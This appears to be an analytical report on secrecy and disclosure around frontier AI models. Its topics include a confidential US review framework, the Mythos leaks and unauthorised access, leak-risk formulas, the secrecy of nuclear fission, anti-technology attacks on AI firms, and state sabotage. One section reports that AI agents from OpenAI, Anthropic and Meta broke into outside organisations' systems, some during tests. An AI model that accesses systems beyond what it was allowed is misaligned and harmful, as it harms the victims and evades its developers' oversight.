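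Outsiders know about the framework mostly from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that present a national security risk, but that neither term is clearly defined. Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. The framework appears to leave out models whose weights anyone can download, which would exclude the Chinese models that most worry Washington.

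During the review, the government would reportedly hold a submitted model in a high-security environment, log access to it and limit its use by the company's employees. That could restrict internal deployment as well as release, at least for a few weeks. A company might have a reason to delay submission until its staff had finished using the model for research.

The argument for keeping the tests confidential is that they concern hacking. A column in Semafor says the framework's real use is to give the American government a head start. That could be valuable for both attack and defence, and the government would want to keep it private anyway. A foreign intelligence service that knew the tests and thresholds might learn which capabilities the NSA considers important and which weaknesses it is trying to fix. The column also suggests the government isn't hiding much yet, because nobody knows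 how to certify an AI model as safe.

Critics reply that the public has to be able to judge rules meant to protect it. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," said Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for enforceable AI rules. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who has co-sponsored a rival bill, wants to put a civilian agency in charge so that people can see and question its decisions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes heavy regulation, objects that the administration is in practice creating a licensing system in secret. Smaller companies fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" models and that the largest developers will shape the rules in private.

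The security argument is convincing for the test questions, the exact thresholds and the results, but much weaker for the rest of the framework. An attacker gains little from knowing which officials take part, how a company can appeal, or how the government chooses the trusted partners who get early access. The order describes the benchmarking process as classified but doesn't describe the framework that way. The administration could therefore publish the procedure and keep the tests secret. If Semafor is right that there is little to hide, publication would have even fewer drawbacks.

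### Whether Mythos belonged in the February risk report

Companies also make voluntary promises to disclose, and it can be hard to tell whether they have kept them. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic introduced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of powerful models, and published a risk report under it. The same day, it gave staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview. The report did not discuss Mythos, and Anthropic did not announce the model until 7 April.

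Under the policy, a risk report covers every publicly deployed model and any internal model that Anthropic determines could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Mythos Preview later proved much better at hacking than any model Anthropic had released. When the system card disclosed when Anthropic first used the model internally, some readers asked whether the February report should have included it.

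Anthropic had at least a strong hint that Mythos was unusual, because the model's progress in training had already prompted the 24-hour review. The company could still say that it had not yet made the determination, since staff had only just received an early version.

Anthropic seems unlikely to have arranged the dates to keep Mythos out of the report, though some readers suspected it had. Waiting one more day to open the model to staff would have served that purpose better. The published dates don't show which came first on 24 February, and Anthropic is not known to have answered the question. It did publish a risk report on Mythos Preview in April.

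The wording of the policy is a bigger problem than the coincidence, because the duty to report depends on a judgement that the company makes privately and can make late. A fixed deadline, such as 30 days after an unusually capable model enters internal use, would have removed most of the doubt. SB 53 can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but this power doesn't help much if the framework lets the developer decide when the duty begins.

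### Two late notices in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. OpenAI researchers later said the agents' behaviour had begun in early May, according to an account of their conference talk that Nolan cites. The company therefore learned that its agents had attacked someone more than two months after the behaviour began.

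OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the breach, according to Axios. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during safety tests, which suggests that one company's disclosure may prompt others to look for similar breaches.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. No deaths or injuries are known, and the damage would have had to exceed $1 billion to count as catastrophic. The attack might have qualified as deception of the developer, but lawyers could argue over whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and whether the test was designed to produce such behaviour. If it did qualify and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the company had until 4 August to tell California. If New York's RAISE Act had been in force, its 72-hour deadline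 would have ended on 23 July.

Disclosure took longer in the second case. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the access and 10 to 40 days after learning of it.

Even if OpenAI had learned of the access as late as 31 August, a 72-hour rule would have required notice by 3 September. A 15-day rule would have allowed notice on 10 September only if OpenAI had found out on or after 26 August. But neither state law clearly covers unauthorised access that causes no injury. Both also count the time from when the developer finds out, so a company that monitors its agents poorly can report an incident later than one that monitors them closely.

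Even a report filed on time might not have reached the victims. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, developers report incidents to a state office, and neither law requires them to tell the organisation whose systems their model entered. Other laws on data breaches or computer crime may require this, depending on the country and the data involved. A simple amendment would require a developer to notify any outside organisation whose systems its model has accessed without permission, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened and whether or not anyone was hurt. The notice could stay confidential while the organisation fixed the vulnerability.

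## Estimating how long a secret will hold

The law often lets a developer keep a new model secret for months, but the secret may not last that long. A leak, theft or accident can cause an uncontrolled reveal, a disclosure at a time the project did not choose. Nobody can predict when one might happen, but even a rough estimate of the risk helps a project decide how many people to tell and how soon to have an announcement ready.

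### How secrets get out

Many secrets get out because someone makes a mistake. In 2018 the names of new iPhones appeared in a public file on Apple's website hours before the launch. Insiders also leak deliberately, for reasons ranging from conscience to money. Thieves steal secrets, sometimes from a supplier with weaker security than the project. Outsiders can infer a secret from signs that people on the project forgot to hide, such as an unfamiliar name in software.

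Some people look for such signs as a hobby. The Next Web describes a private group on the chat service Discord that collects information about unreleased AI models. A developer should therefore assume that somebody is looking for its mistakes.

### The Mythos leak of 26 March 2026

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for 30 days when the public learned that the model existed. On 26 March 2026, the magazine Fortune told Anthropic that outsiders could read nearly 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's blog, including a draft announcement of the model.

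The files were in the content management system Anthropic used to publish its website. According to *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026), the system made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting. The drafts did not appear on the website, but anyone with some technical knowledge could request them without logging in. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, found the material separately.

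*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the draft named the model, said its training was complete and described it as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The draft also revealed the plan to let selected organisations use the model first. Most of the other files were old images and logos, but one described a private retreat in the English countryside that Anthropic's chief executive planned to attend.

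Anthropic closed the files to the public after Fortune contacted it and confirmed the same day that it was testing the model with a small group of customers. It blamed "human error" in setting up the system and said the files did not involve its AI systems, customer data or security architecture.

Five days later Anthropic made another mistake, publishing about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, when it meant to publish only the finished program. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the code gave outsiders further evidence of the unreleased model. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 12 days after the first leak.

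### Unauthorised users of the restricted model

After announcing the model, Anthropic still wanted to control who could use it, but that control may have failed on the first day. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced its limited release and were still using the model two weeks later.

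One member of the group reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) says in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* that the group combined this person's access with a guess about the model's online location. The group reportedly based the guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier stolen from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

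The story is credible, but most coverage repeats Bloomberg's account, which relies on one unnamed person and some documents. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) notes that screenshots and a live demonstration supported that account. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected. The group reportedly didn't use the model for hacking, and nothing suggests that the group copied the weights.

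About 40 companies had official access. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, thought this probably meant that thousands of people had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also concluded that China must already have the model, but the only evidence he offered was how easily the forum had got in.

### A simple model of deliberate leaks

Lindner's reasoning about numbers is easy to put into a formula. Suppose that N people know a secret and each leaks it at an average rate of p per year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak within t years is

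1 − exp(−Npt).

Npt is the expected number of leaks in that time, and exp(−Npt) is the chance that there are none. Suppose the leak rate is 1 per cent per insider per year, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the secret must last six months. With 50 insiders, Npt is 0.25 and the chance of a leak is 22 per cent. With 500 insiders, Npt is 2.5 and the chance is 92 per cent.

A project can also start from the risk it will accept and work out how long a secret can be kept or how many people can be told. At the same rate, a secret has an even chance of lasting about 17 months if 50 people share it, or seven weeks if 500 do. A project that will accept no more than a 10 per cent risk over six months can tell at most 21 people.

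N should include only people who know the particular fact. An employee who knows that a model exists but has never seen its test results can leak its existence but not its scores. People at suppliers, customers and testing organisations who know the fact also count, and they are easy to overlook.

The assumption that people leak independently is doubtful, because a dispute over safety or a round of redundancies could give many employees a reason to talk in the same week. A project should therefore redo its estimate when something upsets its staff.

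### Grimes's estimate from exposed conspiracies

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes used a similar model to test whether large conspiracies could stay hidden. He estimated p from three scandals.

| Scandal | People he counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
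| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Misleading forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

For each scandal, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and calculated the lowest p that would fit. He then used the lowest of the three results, about 4 in a million. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have come out within a few years even if the people involved were extremely discreet.

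For six months of secrecy, the choice of p makes an enormous difference to the simple formula.

| Leak rate per person per year | 50 people | 500 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (illustrative) | 22% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes's highest) | 0.6% | 6% | 46% |
| 0.0004% (Grimes's lowest) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The bottom row should not reassure anyone running a secret project. Grimes deliberately chose assumptions that favoured the conspirators. That was a cautious way to refute conspiracy theories, but it would be reckless to plan for a leak using the same assumptions, because they understate the risk.

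Grimes also counted too many people. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case were the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 300 knew, p would be a hundred times higher, and the chance of a leak among 500 people over six months would rise from 0.1 to about 10 per cent. He acknowledged this but accepted it because he wanted a lower limit for p.

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that Grimes could use only conspiracies that were exposed, since nobody can count the ones that weren't. This makes people look worse at keeping secrets than they are. Hagen adds that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, whereas Edward Snowden took great personal risks to expose PRISM. Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people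 who exposed these scandals had not taken part in them, but he thinks Grimes could fairly reply that they still worked inside the institutions concerned.

The paper also contained a mathematical error. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out that under the paper's equations, the chance that the secret had already come out could fall over time if the group of conspirators was shrinking, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) fixed the equations in *Correction*. The error didn't affect his results for groups of constant size.

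Grimes sets the yearly rate of exposure at 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to Np when Np is small but can never exceed 1. His formula therefore produces another odd result, a 37 per cent chance that a secret lasts a year even if a million people are all certain to talk. The simple formula doesn't cap the rate.

AI company employees face weaker penalties for talking than intelligence officers do, and they often move between rival companies, so they probably leak more readily than Grimes's lowest figure implies. A leak rate between his highest figure and 1 per cent seems a reasonable guess. For 500 people over six months, this gives a 6 to 92 per cent risk of a leak, so the formula is much better for comparing plans than for predicting whether a secret will hold.

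### Why accidents need a separate estimate

Anthropic could have made the same mistake with its publishing system whether 50 employees knew about Mythos or 5,000. The risk of such an accident depends mostly on how many systems hold the secret, whether they keep files private by default, and how often someone checks them. A project can add a separate accident rate, a, to the formula:

1 − exp(−(Np + a)t).

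Suppose a project expects one serious accident every two years, so a is 0.5. Even if only five people know the secret and each leaks it at a rate of 1 per cent a year, the chance that it gets out within six months is 24 per cent, almost all of it from accidents. With 50 insiders, the chance is 39 per cent. Halving the number of insiders would reduce that to 31 per cent, and preventing all accidents instead would reduce it to 22 per cent.

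Accidental leaks are probably more common before a launch. Anthropic's draft, for example, was in the publishing system because the company was preparing to publish it. Such leaks have also become easier to exploit, because AI programming tools can search public systems for misplaced files much faster than a person can.

The precautions take fairly little effort. A project can keep drafts out of its publishing system until the day of the announcement, use a code name that reveals nothing about the work, and regularly search its own public systems as an outsider would. None of this requires hiding anything from the regulators or reviewers who ought to know the secret.

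### When one insider can decide for everyone

Some insiders disclose a secret because they believe it is the right thing to do. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this can go wrong even if everyone means well. When any member of a group can act alone, the person most optimistic about acting in effect decides for the whole group. The larger the group, the more likely this person is to be mistaken.

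Suppose that disclosure would do more harm than good, but each insider has an independent 5 per cent chance of concluding the opposite and disclosing. The chance that at least one of N insiders discloses is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^N. With ten insiders this is 40 per cent, even though each of them will probably make the right choice. Unlike the leak rate, the 5 per cent is the chance of a single mistaken decision and does not depend on time.

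The 40 per cent figure holds only if people judge independently. Colleagues who share the same information and talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes, so the true chance is usually lower. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could each act alone should share their reasons, if they can do so safely. These people could also take a vote, or defer to a law or institution with authority over the decision. If they can't communicate, each should demand a stronger case for acting than if only they could act.

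This is difficult advice for a whistleblower. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote among those colleagues would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders affected by the decision, many of whom might have supported him.

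For an AI project, this reply matters more than the original rule. Employees with valuable shares in the company are poor judges of whether the public should hear about a danger. A project can reduce the chance of a mistaken leak by giving worried employees an independent reviewer with the power to act on their reports. California whistleblower law also protects some reports to the authorities. An employee who has tried these routes and found them useless has a better reason to go public than one who has only lost an argument.

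### The attempt to keep nuclear fission secret

The same problem arises when several laboratories make the same discovery at about the same time, since any of them can publish it. In January 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard learned that others had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. He realised that if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others, the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on fission before Germany could benefit.

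Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard's proposal for secrecy failed. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered it with "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, saying that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed to keep quiet. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning that he was working on fission but saying nothing about secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

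The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. In March, after German troops marched into Czechoslovakia, they asked an American journal to hold back their papers. Szilard's friends then proposed that physicists everywhere keep sending papers to journals, to prove who was first, but ask the journals to delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it although he doubted it would work.

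Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy in principle and his team feared that a rival would publish first and win the money for research on nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees with little standing at Columbia. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's account of the bomb project, gives as another reason that a letter on the subject had apparently already appeared in print. The agreement collapsed, and the Americans published too.

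A second attempt went better, and by the middle of 1940 physicists in the United States and Britain were withholding most of their important results. One was the finding, made by Fermi's group that spring, that carbon could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor to work. German physicists later rejected carbon because of a faulty measurement, which a published American figure might have corrected. MIRI's *New report* (2015), on research by an AI safety institute, therefore calls Szilard's efforts a partial success.

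But the lack of publications was itself a clue. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and he was surprised that no American responded to the published result. He looked through foreign journals and found that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in 1942 he urged Stalin to start a Soviet programme. Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that a project existed but not how to build the weapon, and Soviet spies supplied much of that information.

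An AI company that suddenly stops publishing on one subject could give rivals a similar hint. It would reveal less if it decided in advance not to publish on a broad range of subjects, so that no gap appeared when it made a discovery. Even then, another group may find the same thing independently, as the Paris and New York teams did. A project's estimate should include this risk, which its staff's discipline won't reduce.

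### What to do after a leak

After a leak, a project should find out exactly what got out, close the gap and check who might have copies. If outsiders have learned only that a model exists, the project can still protect everything else. But if someone has stolen the weights, the project can't take them back, so it should immediately warn the government and the people who would have to defend against the model.

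The project should then review its reasons for secrecy separately for each fact it is hiding. After 26 March, Anthropic gained nothing by hiding that Mythos existed, but it still had a good reason to protect the weights. Once attackers can read a fact, staying silent about it mostly keeps it from regulators, customers and others who might use it to prepare.

A false denial would be the worst response. It could break the law if it misled people about a catastrophic risk, and it would make the project's later statements about safety harder to believe. Anthropic did better by confirming the model on the same day. But for the next 12 days the public had no full report on the model's tests or safeguards, even though it knew the company considered the model unusually dangerous. A project can shorten this gap by preparing a brief statement as soon as the secrecy begins. The statement should cover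 what the system is, who has access, what the main risks are and when more information will follow.

Some people need a warning before the public gets one. If leaked files reveal where an executive will be on a certain day, the organisers should change the arrangements. If they contain private information about an employee, the employee should hear about it from the company. If someone steals a copy of a brain emulation, the project should tell the welfare reviewers, the donor's representatives and the emulated person.

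The project should also revise its estimate of how long the remaining secrets will hold, because the leak means that at least one safeguard was weaker than it believed and that journalists and hobbyists now know where to look. It should search its other systems for the same fault, replace predictable names and addresses, and remove access that people no longer need. Looking for a culprit makes sense after a theft, but after an accident it mainly teaches employees to hide their mistakes, and the project needs to hear about the next one quickly.

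## Assessing the threat from extremists and saboteurs

A project that stays secret for fear of violence assumes that its likely attackers don't already know enough to attack it. To judge whether that's true, the people running it need to know who attacks technology, how they choose targets and how often they strike. Possible attackers include extremist networks, unaffiliated individuals and foreign governments. Some would have to discover the project before they could act against it, but many would not.

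### Who attacks technology

Anti-technology extremism is a set of ideas shared by several movements, some of which hate each other. In *Stop the Machines*, the terrorism scholar Mauro Lubrano (2025) finds it mainly among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists.

Insurrectionary anarchists see the fight against technology as part of the fight against capitalism and the state. They believe a "techno-elite" is using machines to build a "prison-society" of surveillance and control. They mostly attack property and usually avoid killing. Eco-extremists believe nature and technology are at war, and they side with nature against humanity. They don't hope for a better society, and they advocate indiscriminate violence. Eco-fascists think technology cuts a supposedly pure white race off from its land. They share the wider far right's readiness for mass murder, as in the El Paso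 shooting of 2019.

Lubrano identifies four beliefs that these groups share. They see technology as a single system, a "megamachine", that nobody can reform piece by piece. They feel a duty to defend nature or some idea of true humanity against it. They expect a catastrophe soon, and they want individuals or small cells to hasten the system's collapse without waiting for leaders. A developer whose product is harmless could still be a target, because someone who holds the first belief sees a medical AI and a military one as parts of the same machine.

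The best-known anti-technology terrorist is Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, who killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1996. His targets included computer scientists and geneticists. His manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, still has admirers in all three milieus.

In Mexico, an eco-extremist network called Individualists Tending Towards the Wild began attacking researchers in 2011 and killed a nanotechnology scientist that year. It claimed 48 attacks across Latin America, but has been less active recently. Its campaign is probably the closest precedent for attacks on AI researchers, because the network chose targets for their field of work rather than for anything they had personally done.

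Some attackers fit none of these groups. A person who thinks AI will cause human extinction may have no objection to cars, vaccines or power stations, and no contact with anarchists.

### Attacks on people and attacks on infrastructure

*War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes two patterns of attack, each with different reasoning. In one, attackers target people who represent the technological system, such as executives and researchers. This rarely stops a company's work, because someone else can take over the job. The attackers aim instead to set an example for others, which anarchists have long called "propaganda of the deed". The Informal Anarchist Federation followed this reasoning in 2012 when it wounded the chief executive of an Italian nuclear engineering company.

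Attackers may also target a representative's property. In spring 2025, anarchist blogs called for attacks on Tesla, and arsonists struck dealerships in several European cities. Large, lawful protests against Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, took place at the same time, which made it hard for outsiders to tell the two campaigns apart.

Other attackers target infrastructure because the system depends on it. They want to interrupt electricity, transport or computing, and the most ambitious hope to speed up the collapse of industrial society. The damage usually reaches people unconnected to the target. When anarchists sabotaged Grenoble's power supply in 2022, they said they were aiming at two microelectronics companies, but thousands of residents and hundreds of businesses lost electricity. In 2024 a German anarchist network, the Vulkangruppe, stopped production at Tesla's factory near Berlin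 for several days. Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros.

Lubrano thinks both patterns tend to escalate, because one encourages imitation and the other is meant to cause collapse, but the record is less clear. He counts at least 13 attacks on technology infrastructure by the Vulkangruppe since 2011, about one a year, and the Mexican network declined without causing any collapse.

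### Incidents since November 2025

| Date | Place | What happened | Reported harm | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Meudon, France | Arson at the construction site of an AI data centre | No figure | An anarchist cell claimed it |
| January 2026 | Berlin | Attack on power cables | 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses lost power | The Vulkangruppe claimed it |
| 3 April 2026 | Rome | Arrest of a 26-year-old for allegedly preparing terrorist acts inspired by Kaczynski | None | Allegation against one man |
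| 6 April 2026 | Indianapolis | Gunfire at a city councillor's home | Damage to the house, no injuries | Police named no suspect at the time |
| 7 April 2026 | Pisa, Italy, and near Bourges, France | Incendiary attacks on a research centre under construction and on electrical facilities | No figure | Anarchist cells claimed both |
| 10 April 2026 | San Francisco | Firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Small fire at a gate, no injuries | One man charged; he pleaded not guilty |
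| 12 April 2026 | San Francisco | Alleged gunfire from a car at the same home | No figure | Police arrested two people; motive unclear |

Lubrano mentions no arrests for the Meudon or Berlin attacks. The cell behind the Meudon fire accused the data centre's operator, Equinix, of complicity in mass surveillance and in the war in Gaza. The Vulkangruppe said it was acting against the fossil fuel industry and the electricity demand of AI data centres.

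Indianapolis councillor Ron Gibson had publicly supported a data centre in his district. Early on 6 April, he woke to gunfire and found a note reading "No data centers" on his doorstep. Wu reports in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician* that bullets landed a few steps from the table where Gibson's eight-year-old son plays. Gibson said at least 15 rounds were fired, according to WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*, though other reports put the number at 13.

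Police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident" but gave no details of a suspect or motive. Lubrano cites it as an example of violence by people without ties to an ideology or network, but that classification is premature if nobody knows who fired. Residents had protested against the data centre for months, mainly over pollution, and nothing links them to the shooting.

### The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama

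Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. They say he threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house at about 4 a.m. on 10 April, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Police say he was carrying a document that warned of "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. It allegedly also stated that someone who tells others to kill "must lead by example", which closely matches the idea of propaganda of the deed.

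The state charges include attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, for Altman and a security guard. They carry penalties from 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors charged the defendant with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. The US attorney said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism.

Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quotes Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, who called the case "a property crime at best" and said the district attorney had overcharged it. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Newsday, 2026).

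At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of standing trial, but his lawyers were not pursuing it at the time. Ward said he had acute psychosis during the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Reports of any later hearing are hard to find, and the allegations remain unproven as far as the public record shows.

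Police also wondered whether he had help. In June they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel about a late checkout, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but it is a reason not to describe him confidently as a lone attacker.

Psychosis and political belief may both have played a part. Moreno-Gama had joined the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development, about two years earlier. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages. None openly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". He had also reportedly called for "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione and the killing of Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Mangione has since pleaded guilty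 to federal charges (Scannell, Brown and del Valle, 2026, *What comes next after Luigi Mangione pleads guilty to federal charges*). Thompson's killing had nothing to do with AI, so an attacker may copy a method and a kind of victim from a different cause.

It is much less certain that the second incident at Altman's home was an attack on him. Two people aged 25 and 23 allegedly fired at the house from a car, and police arrested them on suspicion of negligently discharging a gun. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, counts it as a second attack but adds that it is unclear whether they were targeting Altman. That doubt weakens "two attacks in three days" as evidence of a trend.

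### What the threat figures measure

The number of online threats against AI executives and data centres grew sevenfold between late February and May 2026, according to Liferaft, a company that monitors social media and the dark web for large corporations. That is equivalent to doubling about once a month. But the number fell somewhat in June, according to The Wall Street Journal, which reported the figures in July.

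Liferaft sells threat monitoring, so it benefits when customers are worried. The figure may still be accurate, but the published version gives no starting number, and a rise from 10 threats to 70 would mean something very different from a rise from 10,000 to 70,000. It also doesn't show how many people wrote the threats or how many of the threats were serious. The attack on Altman's home happened in the middle of the period and probably prompted a lot of angry talk from people who would never hurt anyone.

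Such threats vary widely, according to police records that the Journal examined. In June an Oklahoma man told Anthropic that he would bring a pistol to its office because he couldn't reach a human about a refund. A rejected customer like him may be dangerous, but he isn't an anti-technology extremist. In April a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. His statement could have been a threat, a warning or a sign of illness.

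Europol's figures cover actual plots and attacks, but they don't separate out those against technology. Left-wing and anarchist attacks, including failed and foiled ones, made up 46 per cent of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26 per cent in 2024 and 36 per cent in 2025. These shares can rise because other kinds of terrorism decline. Lubrano notes that most of these left-wing and anarchist attacks hit property, that they seldom caused casualties, and that jihadist and far-right terrorism is far deadlier.

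Nobody has a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks. Existing databases list them under headings such as "anarchist", "radical environmentalist" or "right-wing", and Lubrano wants researchers to relabel them. This would help, but researchers would often have to choose between several motives. The Berlin attackers named both fossil fuels and AI, and those in Pisa and Bourges objected to links between research and war. Depending on how strictly researchers applied the label, they could find a handful of anti-technology attacks or a wave of them in the same records.

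Five of the seven incidents in the table happened within ten days, but they had different motives and no known common organiser. Lubrano says it would be misleading to call them a coordinated campaign. In May 2025 he described anti-technology extremists as "still a fringe movement", and a year later he saw an "ongoing escalation". Without a long and consistent count, nobody can say whether attacks have become more common or people have started to notice them.

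Famous AI executives clearly face a real danger. The evidence suggests that the risk to engineers unknown to the public is small, though nobody can quantify it.

### Why anger at AI might turn violent

Most research on AI and terrorism is about how terrorists might use AI. Lubrano takes up an argument that AI can also create grievances that lead to violence, even if the attackers never use it. The argument's central idea is an "accountability gap". Suppose an automated system refuses someone's claim for benefits. Engineers set its rules months earlier, an agency bought it and a clerk passed on the result, so nobody clearly made the decision. The claimant has suffered real harm but can't find the person responsible, and may instead attack a visible target such as a chief executive or a data centre.

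Courts, regulators and trade unions can often give angry people some redress, but with AI they take years to adapt to a technology that spreads in months. People who decide that no lawful remedy exists are more likely to consider violence. Their grievances range from lost jobs and higher electricity prices to state surveillance and deaths connected with chatbots. Fear of extinction is different because the harm lies in the future. Before considering violence, a person has to believe both that the danger is real and that no institution will act in time.

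Hundreds of millions of people have worries of this kind, and almost none of them attack anyone. Defenders of the argument reply that grievance is necessary for such violence but far from sufficient. This is reasonable, but it does little to help a developer estimate the risk, because half the population has such grievances.

The accountability gap also fits the best-known cases rather badly, because attackers seem able to blame named people when responsibility is clear. The writer of the document in the Altman case allegedly knew exactly whom he blamed. If the note is genuine, whoever shot at Gibson's house correctly identified a politician who supported the data centre. Kaczynski targeted scientists and executives decades before algorithms decided benefits claims.

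The claim about closed institutions has better historical support. Parts of France's mostly peaceful anti-nuclear movement turned to sabotage after police killed one demonstrator and wounded more than 100 at a 1977 protest against a nuclear plant at Creys-Malville. But losing a vote or being ignored by a company may not have the same effect as police violence.

### States as saboteurs

Governments could do far more damage to an AI project than any of these extremists. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments would have a strong motive to do so. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They reason that a country that built superintelligence first might be able to dominate all the others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its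 rivals would find either outcome intolerable, so they would try to stop the project before it succeeded.

They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly interfere with training, for example through a cyberattack, and might bomb the data centres if nothing else worked. If every government expected this response, none would try to race ahead alone. The three authors think this already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers. They want governments to make the standoff safer by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspection of each other's projects.

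Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A government can retaliate after a nuclear attack because the explosion is unmistakable. To stop superintelligence, it would have to strike beforehand, based on an estimate of what a rival's computers were about to produce. Training looks much the same from outside whether it will produce a better chatbot or something far more powerful, and an important advance might come from a new algorithm that needs no new buildings. If governments can't agree on how much progress would justify an attack, one may cross that threshold without realising it, and another may attack a project that was never close to it.

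Sabotage might also fail. A cyberattack could delay a project for only a few weeks before its engineers restored a saved copy and carried on with better security. Bombing data centres would have a greater effect, but it could start a war if the country has nuclear weapons, so the threat may not be believable. A supporter of the theory can answer that deterrence doesn't require certainty, because a government might hold back if it thought sabotage was fairly likely, especially when a delay of several months would end its lead. Deterrence of this kind works better against a cautious government than against one that believes it is about to win.

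The theory also gives governments a reason to hide their most advanced projects, since a secret project is harder to find and sabotage. But their rivals must then act on suspicion. A rival that discovers a hidden project could conclude from the secrecy that its purpose was hostile. It might also suspect a hidden project where none exists, and could attack the country because of it.

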